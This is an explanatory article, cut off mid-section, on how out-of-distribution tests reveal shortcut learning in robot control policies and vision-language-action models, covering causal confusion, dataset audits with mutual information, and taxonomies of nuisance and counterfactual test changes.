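# Out-of-distribution generalisation tests for robot control policies

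## What a shifted test can show about a robot policy

A robot control policy is a learned function that turns what a robot observes into its next actions. Developers usually judge a policy by how often it completes its task under its training conditions. In an out-of-distribution generalisation test, or shifted test, the tester changes chosen features of the scene or the instruction from what they were in training, holds the rest fixed and records what the robot does. The aim is to find out which rule the policy has learned. For example, if an object always stood in the same spot during training, a robot arm can complete every training task by moving to that spot, and this stays hidden until someone moves the object.

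### Policies, episodes and training

A policy works in a loop. It takes in an observation and outputs an action, the robot moves, and the movement changes the next observation. An episode (called a rollout in some papers) is one attempt at a task, from reset to success, failure or time limit.

Developers train policies in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, they write a reward, a formula that assigns a number to each step, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected total over an episode. One large family of algorithms raises the probability of actions that led to high totals and lowers the probability of actions that led to low ones. Imitation learning starts from demonstrations, which a person often records by steering the robot remotely. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to closely match what the demonstrator did in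 each recorded situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) favours demonstrations where rewards are hard to write, where a policy can exploit mistakes in them, or where free exploration by a robot may be expensive or unsafe. Reinforcement learning may be the better choice where trial runs are cheap.

A cloned policy has two scores that are easy to confuse: its error on the recorded actions and its success when it controls the robot. A low error does not guarantee success, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the robot meets. A small mistake can move the arm to a position that no demonstrator visited, where the policy has no example to follow. "Training score" here means the share of successful episodes under training conditions.

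### The reaching task

In a reaching task an arm must bring its hand to a target. The versions differ mainly in what the arm observes.

The simplest version uses only numbers. *Reinforcement Learning Experiments and Benchmark for Solving Robotic Reaching Tasks* (Aumjaud, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2020) studies a six-joint arm. The policy observes the three coordinates of the hand and the six joint angles, and outputs a change to each angle. The reward at each step is minus the squared distance between hand and target. An episode ends after 100 steps, or sooner if the hand comes within half a millimetre of the target. An episode succeeds if the hand ends within a set distance of the target, and the paper reports results for thresholds from 50 mm down to 5 mm.

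*Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (Weihing and Eivazi, 2026) adds the target's position to the observation and draws both the target and the starting pose at random from the arm's full workspace. Each episode lasts five simulated seconds and succeeds if the hand touches a 1 cm target at least once and the arm never collides with itself. The best policies succeeded in 96.1% of episodes on one commercial arm and 98.8% on another.

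Even on such a simple task, the success rule misses large differences in behaviour. Weihing and Eivazi compared policies that output target joint angles with policies that output changes of angle. Their success rates were 96.5% and 96.4%, but the policies that output target angles jittered in and out of the target about 20 times per episode, while the others nearly always stayed there once they arrived.

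A policy can receive camera images instead of coordinates, and it then has to locate the target in the image. If several objects stand on the table, it also needs an instruction to pick out the right one. *A Universal Semantic-Geometric Representation for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) describes a task in which the arm must reach the ball of the colour named in the instruction. The three balls differ only in colour and lie at random positions, so the policy cannot use position to identify the right one. Much robot training data lacks this safeguard. In *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022), the robot must touch the correct one of two objects without pushing either of them far.

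Many current instruction-following policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web and training it further to output robot actions. The term originated with the RT-2 model, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026). A VLA takes in one or more camera images, a written instruction and, for arms, usually the robot's own joint state. It typically outputs a chunk, or short run of future actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to models that generate control commands directly, which excludes systems that only choose from a set of ready-made skills.

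### Three rules with the same score

Suppose that every training scene has a red cube on the left of the table and a blue ball on the right, and that the arm's task is to reach the cube. At least three rules would work, namely "go left", "go to red" and "go to the cube". All three take the hand to the same place in every training episode, so all three score 100%. They also earn the same reward in reinforcement learning and match the demonstrations equally well in imitation learning, so neither the reward nor the demonstrations favour one rule over another. Collecting more episodes from the same set-up would not distinguish the rules, and neither would testing on held-out episodes, because the cube is red and on the left in those too.

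Aumjaud and colleagues trained some policies with the target always in one place, and several of the algorithms then brought the hand within 50 mm of it in every evaluation episode. By their description, most of these policies did not receive the target's coordinates as input. The only exceptions were the two variants with hindsight experience replay, a technique that also learns from failed attempts by treating the place the hand reached as the goal. When Aumjaud and colleagues trained afresh with a new random target in each episode, those two variants succeeded in 67% and 64% of episodes, and the other algorithms did no better than random movement. The paper suggests poorly chosen training settings as the likely reason for this failure, but the missing coordinates look like a simpler explanation. In either case, a perfect score with a fixed target is no evidence that a policy uses the target's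 position.

The general problem is older than VLAs. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and appeared in the other two corners, so shape, size and location each gave the right answer. The network learned to use location, and its performance fell to chance once the researchers controlled for it. They call this a shortcut, meaning a rule that does well on data like the training data and fails elsewhere. A robot policy has learned a shortcut when it fits the training data by relying on a cue that does not determine the right action.

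People decide which rule is the intended one. If the user wants whatever is red, "go to red" is correct and "go to the cube" is the shortcut. The tester therefore has to write down the intended rule before the test. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the term "contract" for an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a test can prove false.

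D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different models with equally good scores on held-out data. When they changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, the resulting models behaved differently under altered conditions. A test result for one robot policy may therefore not hold for another policy trained the same way.

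They also separate underspecification from cases where the misleading cue improves the training score. One example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks could carry information missing from the rest of the picture, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. The red cube is a milder problem because going to the cube doesn't lower a policy's training score, and removing the shortcut need not lower it either.

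Test conditions are in-distribution when they come from the same range and combination of conditions as the training data, and out-of-distribution when they do not. A new combination of familiar conditions is therefore out-of-distribution. In a real-robot experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) further trained π0, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, on two sets of demonstrations. One set paired camera viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other paired viewpoint B with instruction D. They then tested the policy with instruction D from viewpoint A. Training had included both, but never together, and the policy carried out instruction C, so the viewpoint had determined the task.

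### Relevant and irrelevant factors

Xing and colleagues also put the idea in symbols. Let x be the observation and y the action. Behind each observation lie a number of factors, such as the positions of the objects, the instruction, the background and the camera viewpoint. Some of them determine the right action, and these form the set u. The remaining factors form the set v. Correct behaviour then satisfies

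p(y | x) = p(y | u)

which means that once u is known, v adds nothing about what to do. Write π for the trained policy. A shortcut exists when

π(y | x) ≠ π(y | u)

or in words, when the policy's output changes with v although u has stayed the same. This can happen when u and v go together in the training data, as viewpoint and instruction did on the real robot. A new viewpoint does change every pixel of the image, so the policy has a different picture to process, but the arm's movement across the table should come out the same.

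In the cube example, the cube's position belongs to u and its colour to v. A "go to red" policy breaks the condition, but a "go left" policy meets it, because it always moves to the same spot whatever v is. The "go left" policy is still faulty because it also moves to that spot when u, the cube's position, changes.

The gap occurs in practice. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, compared six VLAs and found that three of them usually responded to an instruction by moving the arm to where the named object had stood in the training data. The instruction is part of u, so these models do respond to something relevant, but they respond too little to the object's present position, which is also part of u.

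A tester therefore has to check that the policy's output stays the same under a nuisance change, which alters the scene or the instruction but not the required action. The output should also change correctly under a counterfactual change, which makes a different action the right one. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) offers a workable criterion for telling the two apart, which is whether an expert would have to act differently. By this criterion, moving the cube is a counterfactual change and replacing the tablecloth is a nuisance change.

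### Why reaching suits this work

Many robot tasks are scored only as success or failure. A robot that has to put a packet of butter in a basket can fail because it grasped badly, dropped the packet, missed the basket or went for the milk, and the score is zero each time. In a reaching task, the tester can measure the positions of the hand and the objects at every step, and so can see where a wrong reach went. If the tester moves the cube and the hand travels smoothly to the empty spot on the left, the behaviour fits "go left" and contradicts "go to the cube". If the hand stalls in mid-air, its behaviour fits neither explanation.

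*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a simulated tabletop benchmark of 130 tasks, each with a written instruction, 50 human demonstrations and an automatic check of whether the goal has been met. It is now the most widely reported benchmark for VLAs, according to Kadam and Parsa. Recent models score around 97 to 98% on it, so researchers build many of their shifted tests by altering its scenes.

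Zhang and colleagues studied five of these tasks, which involve picking up an object and placing it. They recorded where the gripper first closed, rather than whether the task succeeded. The reach rate is the share of episodes in which the gripper first closed on the requested object. It can be higher than the success rate, since a robot may find the right object and then fumble it. In one test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five of the six models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been during training, on whatever was there now. The success rate alone would hardly have distinguished this from an arm that had lost all ability to move sensibly, since both would score near zero.

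The arm's destination still does not show why it went there, because in that test the object's position in training was also where the scene's usual task began. The arm could have been responding to either the familiar scene or the words. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues left the scene unchanged and requested a different object in it. Three of the models moved the arm where the scene's usual task would have taken it. The other three, in most episodes, moved it to where the newly requested object had been in training.

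## Finding the cues that training leaves interchangeable

A shifted test has to separate cues that occurred together in training, so the tester first needs a list of those cues. Only a cue that predicts the right action in the training data can become a shortcut, because a rule based on any other cue would fit that data badly. Some of these cues are easy to see. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) describe a person teaching a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup that stands next to a bowl in every demonstration. The arm might learn to reach for the cup, or for the place beside the bowl. They found that a robot trained on this task with existing methods could come to rely on the bowl and fail once the bowl was gone.

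Other cues are harder to notice because the demonstrator's own actions produce them.

### Causal confusion

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a driving example. A car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One policy learns from images that include the dashboard, and another learns from the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both match the recorded driving closely, but only the policy trained without the dashboard drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

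The brake light is an effect of braking, but in a recording it predicts braking well. Suppose the driver brakes for three seconds, the camera takes ten frames per second and the light lags the brake by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then right in 29 of the 30 braking frames and makes one more mistake just after the driver releases the pedal. But when the policy is driving, the light comes on only if the policy has already braked, so the rule never starts the braking. This is causal confusion, in which a policy fails because it responds to something that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them.

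De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the policy's input. In the games, this action appeared as a small number in the corner of the image. Policies with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match policies without it or never matched them. In Pong, the extra input lowered the error on held-out demonstrations, but the policy played worse. They also cite a driving study in which a policy that received the car's past path predicted the expert better than one that did not. On the road, the policy with the past path needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions.

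Held-out demonstrations can't expose a policy's reliance on its previous action, because that action predicts the next one in them too. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) mentions work that rejects the name given to this fault and attributes it to feedback instead, where the policy's own actions lead it into situations unlike the training data. Either way, the previous action should be among the cues that testers check.

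### Cues in the robot's own state and history

Two cases of this kind have names. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the copycat problem, in which a policy that receives past observations learns to repeat its previous action. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes the inertia problem, in which a policy can learn that low speed means no acceleration, because a car standing at a red light in one frame is nearly always still standing in the next. The policy then stops too often and has trouble starting again.

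A policy can come to rely almost entirely on one such cue. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a drone policy on about 5.5 million frames of expert flight through simulated forests. On held-out frames, its median error in predicting the next velocity command was 0.02 m/s, but it completed none of its 60 missions. Lee then replaced one input at a time with the same input from another frame. Replacing the last command changed the policy's output by a median of 0.85 m/s, while replacing the image or goal changed it by only 0.01 m/s. The policy was largely repeating its last command, which in the expert's flights differs from the next one by only about 0.02 m/s. When Lee withheld the last command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead. The list of cues therefore needs to include close substitutes for each cue, because a policy that loses one may rely on another.

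A robot arm's joint angles can also be such a cue. If every demonstration starts in the same pose and follows much the same path, the angles alone show how far the movement has got and what comes next. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) reports that policies with joint state as an input overfitted to the training paths. Using only wide-angle wrist cameras raised the average success rate from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% at new horizontal positions. However, *Improving Robustness to Out-of-Distribution States in Imitation Learning* (2025) found that a policy relied too heavily on joint state when opening a drawer but needed it to push a button precisely.

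More varied data can often break such a link, but Guo and colleagues describe a case where no amount of data would. They add a small correction module to a frozen robot policy. The module trains on moments when a human operator takes over, and it learns to predict the operator's action minus the policy's proposed action. If the module receives the proposed action as an input, it can cancel that action, and it then has to learn the operator's whole behaviour from a handful of examples. They prove that this is equivalent to cloning the operator directly, so they leave the proposed action out of the module's input.

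### How combined datasets create cues

Cues in the scene often come from how people collect data. Large robot datasets combine many smaller ones, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. Xing and colleagues found that only 165 of the 182,158 tasks in Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection of more than a million episodes, occur in more than one sub-dataset. Recognising the setting therefore narrows down the task. When the researchers told three policies trained on OXE to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another.

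To measure how closely the relevant factors u and the irrelevant factors v are linked in a dataset, Xing and colleagues use entropy and mutual information. The entropy H of a factor is its uncertainty in bits, which for n equally likely values is log₂ n. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other, and it equals H(u) + H(v) − H(u, v), where H(u, v) is the entropy of the pair. They normalise it as follows:

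Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

The result is 0 if u and v are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

Now take two sub-datasets of equal size that have no value of u or v in common, and suppose that u and v are independent within each. Let u be the object's position and v the camera viewpoint. The viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset an episode belongs to and nothing else about the position, so I(u, v) is exactly 1 bit. The entropy of the position over the whole dataset is the average of its entropies in the two sub-datasets, plus 1 bit for which sub-dataset it is, and the same holds for the viewpoint. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, then H(u) + H(v) = C/2 + 2, and therefore

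Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

With four equally likely positions and four equally likely viewpoints in each sub-dataset, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C is 8 bits and the result is 4/12, or 1/3. Calculating it directly from the whole dataset gives the same result. There are 8 positions and 8 viewpoints, so H(u) and H(v) are 3 bits each, and there are 2 × 16 = 32 equally likely pairs, so H(u, v) is 5 bits. The mutual information is therefore 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 bit, and twice this divided by H(u) + H(v) is 2/6, or 1/3. With only one position and one viewpoint in each sub-dataset, C is 0 and the result is 1.

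The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, so extra variety does not remove the link. Even with four viewpoints per sub-dataset, the viewpoint still rules out half of the positions. With one position per sub-dataset, the viewpoint is enough to determine where to go, but with four, the policy has to get 2 more bits from the objects or the instruction. A policy that has learned to do this no longer needs the viewpoint, which may be why variety helps in practice.

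Sharing values between the sub-datasets weakens the link itself. For every shared position and every shared viewpoint, add up its probabilities in the two sub-datasets, and call the total K. It runs from 0, when they share nothing, to 4, when they share everything. Xing and colleagues derive the bound

Ī(u, v) ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − K)

If the sub-datasets in the example shared two of their four positions and two of their four viewpoints, K would be 2 and the bound would be 0.2, compared with an exact value of 0.1.

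The proof also needs each shared value to be equally common in both sub-datasets, a condition that the paper doesn't state. Suppose both contain the same two positions and the same two viewpoints, but one uses the first position and the first viewpoint 90% of the time each, and the other uses them 10% of the time. K is then 4 and the bound is 0, but the true value is about 0.32. Checking that every combination occurs somewhere in the data is therefore not enough. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives a practical example. A robot has to pull a book vertically from a shelf when another book is stacked on it. The demonstrations include this movement against both white and dark backgrounds, but horizontal pulls appear mostly against white. A policy may then ignore the stacked book and pull horizontally because the background is white.

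If viewpoint and instruction are equally good predictors, the measure also does not show which one a policy will use. Xing and colleagues suggest that training favours the factor that differs more between sub-datasets, though this remains a hypothesis for large networks. In a simple linear model, doubling the distance between two groups' values of a factor roughly doubles the first training update to that factor's weight. Images in OXE differ more between sub-datasets than instructions do, which would explain why policies relied on the scene rather than the instruction.

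### Experiments that tie the viewpoint to the task

Xing and colleagues tested their account in the LIBERO simulator, on ten tasks in which the arm puts a bowl on a plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts, and the instruction names that place. The researchers removed a second bowl from the scene and built two sub-datasets, each with its own set of bowl positions and its own range of viewpoints. Each task had 200 demonstrations, made by rendering 50 original ones from four random viewpoints. For the tests, they paired the bowl positions from each sub-dataset with the viewpoints from the other.

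People watched a video of each test episode and scored it 1 if the policy clearly did the task that went with the viewpoint, 0.5 if the behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, successfully or not. The average score measures the degree of shortcut learning. The tests covered Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction, and two VLAs, MiniVLA and π0. For all three, wider viewpoint ranges within each sub-dataset and smaller gaps between the ranges reduced shortcut learning. Success on the reversed pairings rose above zero only after shortcut learning had begun to decline. More bowl positions also helped the two VLAs, but not Diffusion Policy.

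More variety in the training data made generalisation worse when it was tied to the task. Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, and MiniVLA's success on the test pairings fell to zero. The formula fits this result, giving about 0.46 for ten equally common tasks split evenly between two viewpoints and 1 for ten tasks that each have their own viewpoint.

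These experiments show that tied factors can cause shortcuts, but not how often they do so in ordinary training, because the researchers chose viewpoint ranges around the point where each policy's behaviour changed.

In the real-robot test where π0 followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction, 20 demonstrations showed a tissue bag being moved to a plate, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 showed a snack bag being moved, all filmed by the right camera. Both bags were always on the table, so the instruction and the camera identified the target equally well. In a similar set-up for which the paper gives scores, the shortcut degree was 0.6 and the success rate was 20%, so the viewpoint did not decide every episode. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both cameras reduced the shortcut degree to 0.

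Later experiments confirm the effect and show that the data alone do not determine it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeats the LIBERO test with another VLA and reports a shortcut degree of 0.73 and no successes. For *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on the same two tasks, with a different viewpoint for each task. They counted a shortcut when the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl's location. The table gives their results for the largest difference in viewpoint, averaged over three training runs.

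| Policy | Success, training pairings | Success, reversed pairings | Shortcut, reversed pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

SmolVLA never took the shortcut but still failed in 90% of the reversed episodes, so avoiding the shortcut does not show that a policy can do the task. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced its vision-language model with an earlier version, the shortcut rate rose to 45% on average and varied widely between runs.

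A real-robot experiment suggests that adding a second cue can make a policy more likely to take a shortcut. The robot had to put a cup on the left or right target, and in training the cup's colour matched the correct side. When the test reversed the colours, the policy with the earlier vision-language model took the shortcut in 17.5% of episodes. When a towel in the background also matched the side in training, and the test reversed both cues, it took the shortcut in 100% of episodes. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

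### Auditing a training set

An audit can start as a spreadsheet with one row per episode and a column for each factor that might matter: the target object, its position, colour and neighbouring objects, the wording of the instruction, the camera, background and lighting, the arm's starting pose, the date and the demonstrator. Kim and colleagues warn that starting states, object layouts, instruction templates, task frequencies and demonstrators' styles can all mislead a policy, although their method deals only with visual cues.

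The tester should first look for columns that never change, because mutual information does not detect them. For the cube that is always red and always on the left, both entropies are 0 and the formula gives 0/0. The tester can then count how often each pair of values occurs together. An empty cell in the resulting table is a combination that never appeared in training, and very uneven counts are a warning even if no cell is empty. The order of recording can also link a cue to the task. In one OXE sub-dataset, people's activity changed the background at about the same times as the task changed. In another, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, so it created no such link.

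Some cues will not be recorded in any metadata column. Xing and colleagues passed the first image of each episode through pretrained vision networks and plotted the results. The OXE sub-datasets formed separate clusters, and some split into several. A tester can look through the images in each cluster to see what they share.

A useful check for cues in the robot's history is to calculate the error of a rule that only repeats the last action. If the policy's error on held-out demonstrations is no lower than the rule's, that error isn't evidence that the policy uses its camera. In Lee's drone data, both errors were about 0.02 m/s.

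A tester can also train a policy without one of its inputs. *LangForce* (2026) left out the instructions on 24 simulated household tasks. The policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of episodes and the policy trained with them in 47.8%, so the scene alone was nearly enough to identify the task. *APT* (2026) explains this using conditional entropy: if the image nearly determines the instruction, the instruction can add very little to the prediction of the action.

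A tester who can control how demonstrations start can use statistics to rule out some cues. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) used a simulated two-joint arm that reaches for a black dot. A red dot in the corner of the image showed the previous action. They started each demonstration from a random state and examined each visual feature at the first moment, before a shared history could correlate the features with one another. They masked a feature if it did not vary with any part of the starting state that also affected the expert's next few actions. With enough demonstrations, and under assumptions such as an expert whose rule stays the same over time, this method never masks a feature that the expert used. The resulting policy reached the black dot much better than an ordinary cloned policy, but not as well as one trained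 with the red dot covered by hand. Pfrommer and colleagues think this is probably because their software did not separate the image cleanly into features.

An audit can miss cues that work only in combination. Suppose the target is on the left when the lamp is on and the cloth is blue, or when the lamp is off and the cloth is white, and on the right otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the lamp nor the cloth predicts the side on its own, but together they determine it. Checking every combination quickly becomes impossible as the number of columns grows, so the tester has to check only the plausible ones.

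A dataset can have a correct instruction for every episode and still pair each instruction with a single place, which leaves the two cues interchangeable. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) presents a tool for finding demonstrations whose instruction does not match the movement, which is a different fault.

Pretraining is the hardest gap to close. A VLA may have learned from a huge collection before it saw the tester's demonstrations, and Xing and colleagues say they could not identify the specific false cues that policies pick up from one such collection, OXE. π0 and SmolVLA gave different results on the same data, so even a complete list of cues would contain only candidates. The tester has to change the cues and watch the robot to find out which ones a particular policy uses.

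## Choosing what to change and what to hold fixed

To find out which cues in the training data a policy uses, the tester builds scenes in which those cues no longer agree. For each scene, the tester decides what to change and what to hold fixed, mainly considering whether the change makes a different action correct.

### Nuisance and counterfactual changes

A tester needs both nuisance changes, which should leave behaviour the same, and counterfactual changes, which should alter it. A policy that repeats its training movement whatever happens will pass every nuisance test. A policy that reacts to anything new may follow a moved cube, but it may also change its behaviour when only the tablecloth is different.

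A score averaged over both kinds can hide a policy that never selects a new action. Let w be the share of test episodes with a nuisance change, N the success rate in those episodes and C the success rate in the counterfactual ones. The average is then

score = wN + (1 − w)C

A policy that perfectly repeats its training movement in every episode has N = 1 and C = 0, so its score is w, the share of episodes with nuisance changes. If that share is nine tenths, the policy scores 90%. A policy that always goes to the right object but drops it one time in five scores only 80%.

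A policy's success rate can vary widely with the kind of change tested. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, tested the VLA π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes and instructions. On the tasks that vary the object, π0.5 succeeded in 99.0% of episodes with a reworded instruction and 94.4% with a new object appearance, but in only 18.2% with swapped positions and 11.0% with a different requested task. The average of about 56% is far from all four results.

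A high score on reworded instructions is especially easy to misread, because rewording doesn't affect a policy that ignores the instruction. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), another benchmark that alters LIBERO, includes 22 changes that take effect before the episode starts. Only one of them, a paraphrase, affects the instruction. With the paraphrase, the VLA OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 94.6% of episodes, compared with 97.1% with no change. But the paper also describes high-scoring models that moved almost exactly as before when meaningless tokens replaced the instruction.

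The same alteration can be a nuisance change for one task and a counterfactual change for another. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) points out that which kind it is depends on both the task and the current state. In one example from *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), moving a patch of light reduced the VLA OpenVLA's performance at predicting actions by 36%, and moving a drawer handle reduced it by 32%. The paper treats both the light and the handle as irrelevant to the task. If the robot had to open the drawer, the handle would be its target, and moving it would call for a different action.

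### Two scenes that separate three rules

In the cube example, "go left", "go to red" and "go to the cube" all fit the training scenes, where the red cube is on the left and the blue ball on the right. Scene A swaps the two objects. Scene B has a red ball on the left and a blue cube on the right.

| Rule | Training | Scene A: blue ball left, red cube right | Scene B: red ball left, blue cube right |
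|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | left | left | left |
| Go to red | left | right | left |
| Go to the cube | left | right | right |

Two scenes are enough to separate the three rules, because each rule gives a different pair of results. One scene is not enough, because the hand can go to only two places, so at least two of the rules must send it to the same one. Scene A shows whether the policy follows the place or the object, but not whether it follows the object's colour or shape. Scene B separates the colour rule from the shape rule, but "go left" and "go to red" both send the hand left.

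None of the three rules gives left in scene A and right in scene B. A policy that followed "go to blue" would, but it would have failed in training, so a tester who sees this pair of results should suspect chance or a rule that is missing from the list. Adding a third scene, with a blue cube on the left and a red ball on the right, makes such cases easier to spot. Across the three scenes, "go left" gives left, left, left; "go to red" gives right, left, right; and "go to the cube" gives right, right, left. Any two of these patterns differ in two scenes, so a single stray result produces a pattern that fits none of the rules.

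The tester should put the objects on exactly the two spots used in training and keep the camera, lighting, instruction and starting pose the same. If the cube stood on a third spot in scene A, a failure might only mean that the policy cannot reach that spot. The tester should also check that the policy can reach the right-hand spot, because the arm never had to go there in training. Without this check, if the hand goes left in scene A, the tester cannot tell whether the policy is following "go left" or is unable to go anywhere else. If the policy has learned another task that requires reaching to the right, the tester can use that task for the check.

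Scene B has no correct answer if the task is "reach the red cube", because there is no red cube on the table. Whichever way the hand goes, the result shows a preference, unless the tester stated in advance that, say, shape defines the target, in which case it can be an error. Scene A can therefore count towards a success rate, but scene B's results should be reported separately as the share of episodes that went each way.

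Such a preference may be specific to a single trained policy. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied whether agents follow colour or shape in a simplified maze game, using more than 1,000 trained agents and over 10 million test episodes. Earlier work had suggested that agents prefer colour to shape. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Retraining with only a different random seed could change the preference.

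Their explanation also suggests that "go to red" may be too coarse a description. A policy that responds to the red channel might also go to a white ball, because white is bright in all three channels. The two scenes distinguish only between the rules that the tester thought of. For instance, they cannot distinguish "go to red" from "avoid blue", because each scene has one red object and one blue one.

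### A taxonomy of changes

Real tasks have many more factors than colour, shape and place, so a tester needs a way to list the possible changes. Gao and colleagues built a taxonomy for this, called ★-Gen. A change is visual if it alters the images the policy starts from, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if it alters what an expert would do. A change can have more than one of these labels, so there are seven possible combinations. They divide these combinations into 22 axes, or groups of similar changes. The examples below mostly start from the task "put carrot on plate".

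| Labels | Axes | Examples | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 4 | lighting, surface colour, camera position | nuisance |
| Semantic | 5 | "the orange object" for the carrot, typing errors | nuisance |
| Visual and semantic | 1 | a new object colour where the instruction names the colour | nuisance |
| Behavioural | 2 | a heavier object, a more slippery surface | counterfactual |
| Visual and behavioural | 5 | an object in a new place, a higher surface | counterfactual |
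| Semantic and behavioural | 4 | putting the carrot in the sink instead | counterfactual |
| All three | 1 | a courgette instead of the carrot | counterfactual |

Changes with the behavioural label are counterfactual, which gives the taxonomy twelve counterfactual axes and ten nuisance axes. For example, swapping the cube and the ball is both a visual and a behavioural change, so it is counterfactual.

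No benchmark has to cover all 22 axes. For their real-robot benchmark, Gao and colleagues chose four basic tasks and 55 changes on 13 axes, leaving out some axes that did not suit the tasks. They also recorded new demonstrations in the test scene. Other researchers had tried to rebuild a scene from someone else's dataset, but any mistake in the rebuilding adds an unintended change. The main experiment ran three models five times each per condition, for a total of 885 trials.

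The models usually coped better with purely visual changes than with behavioural ones, except when the camera viewpoint was new. Gao and colleagues therefore advise researchers to give purely visual axes other than viewpoint a lower priority. They also checked whether models that did well on one axis did well on others with the same labels. The average correlation was 0.84 among visual axes but −0.07 among semantic ones. Performance on one visual axis may therefore roughly predict performance on the others, while success with typing errors gives little idea of success with "the orange object". However, correlations across so few models are only weak evidence.

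Later benchmarks have adapted the list. *REALM* (2025) uses 14 of the 22 changes and adds a separate one for lighting. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* groups its changes by the part of the system they affect, such as the robot, the camera input or the timing of actions. This helps engineers decide what to repair, but testers who want to know whether a policy selects new actions have to regroup the results. For example, the "environment" group includes both new table textures, which don't change the required action, and replacement objects, which may need a different grasp.

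Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, present 80 simulated two-armed tasks in four furnished rooms. They chose three groups of changes:

- visual changes, namely lighting, blur and small random shifts of the image;
- object changes, namely new surface materials and textures, unfamiliar obstacles and unfamiliar versions of the target;
- language changes, such as irrelevant background, polite filler or an indirect description of the target.

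Li and colleagues kept the layout, the robot's pose and the goal fixed when they changed the objects, and kept the requested task the same when they changed the language. The visual, object and language changes are therefore largely nuisance changes, and success fell by an average of only 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each of three VLAs. The language changes alone lowered success by 0.06 to 0.08. Success rose slightly under the visual changes, and Li and colleagues attribute this rise partly to chance.

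Clutter was varied separately, by placing obstacles in the space that the arm sweeps through in a demonstration, so the arm had to take a different path. This makes clutter a behavioural change, and it lowered success by 0.09 to 0.13.

However, this drop does not measure out-of-distribution generalisation, because half of the training demonstrations had the same amounts of clutter. Li and colleagues also trained π0.5 on clean scenes only and tested it on 12 of the tasks. Its success rate was 0.71 in clean scenes and 0.24 in cluttered ones. When it was trained on the same number of demonstrations, half of them cluttered, the rates were 0.78 and 0.50. Cluttered scenes were out of distribution only for the policy trained on clean scenes, so a tester has to know what is in a policy's training data before choosing what to change.

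### One change at a time or several at once

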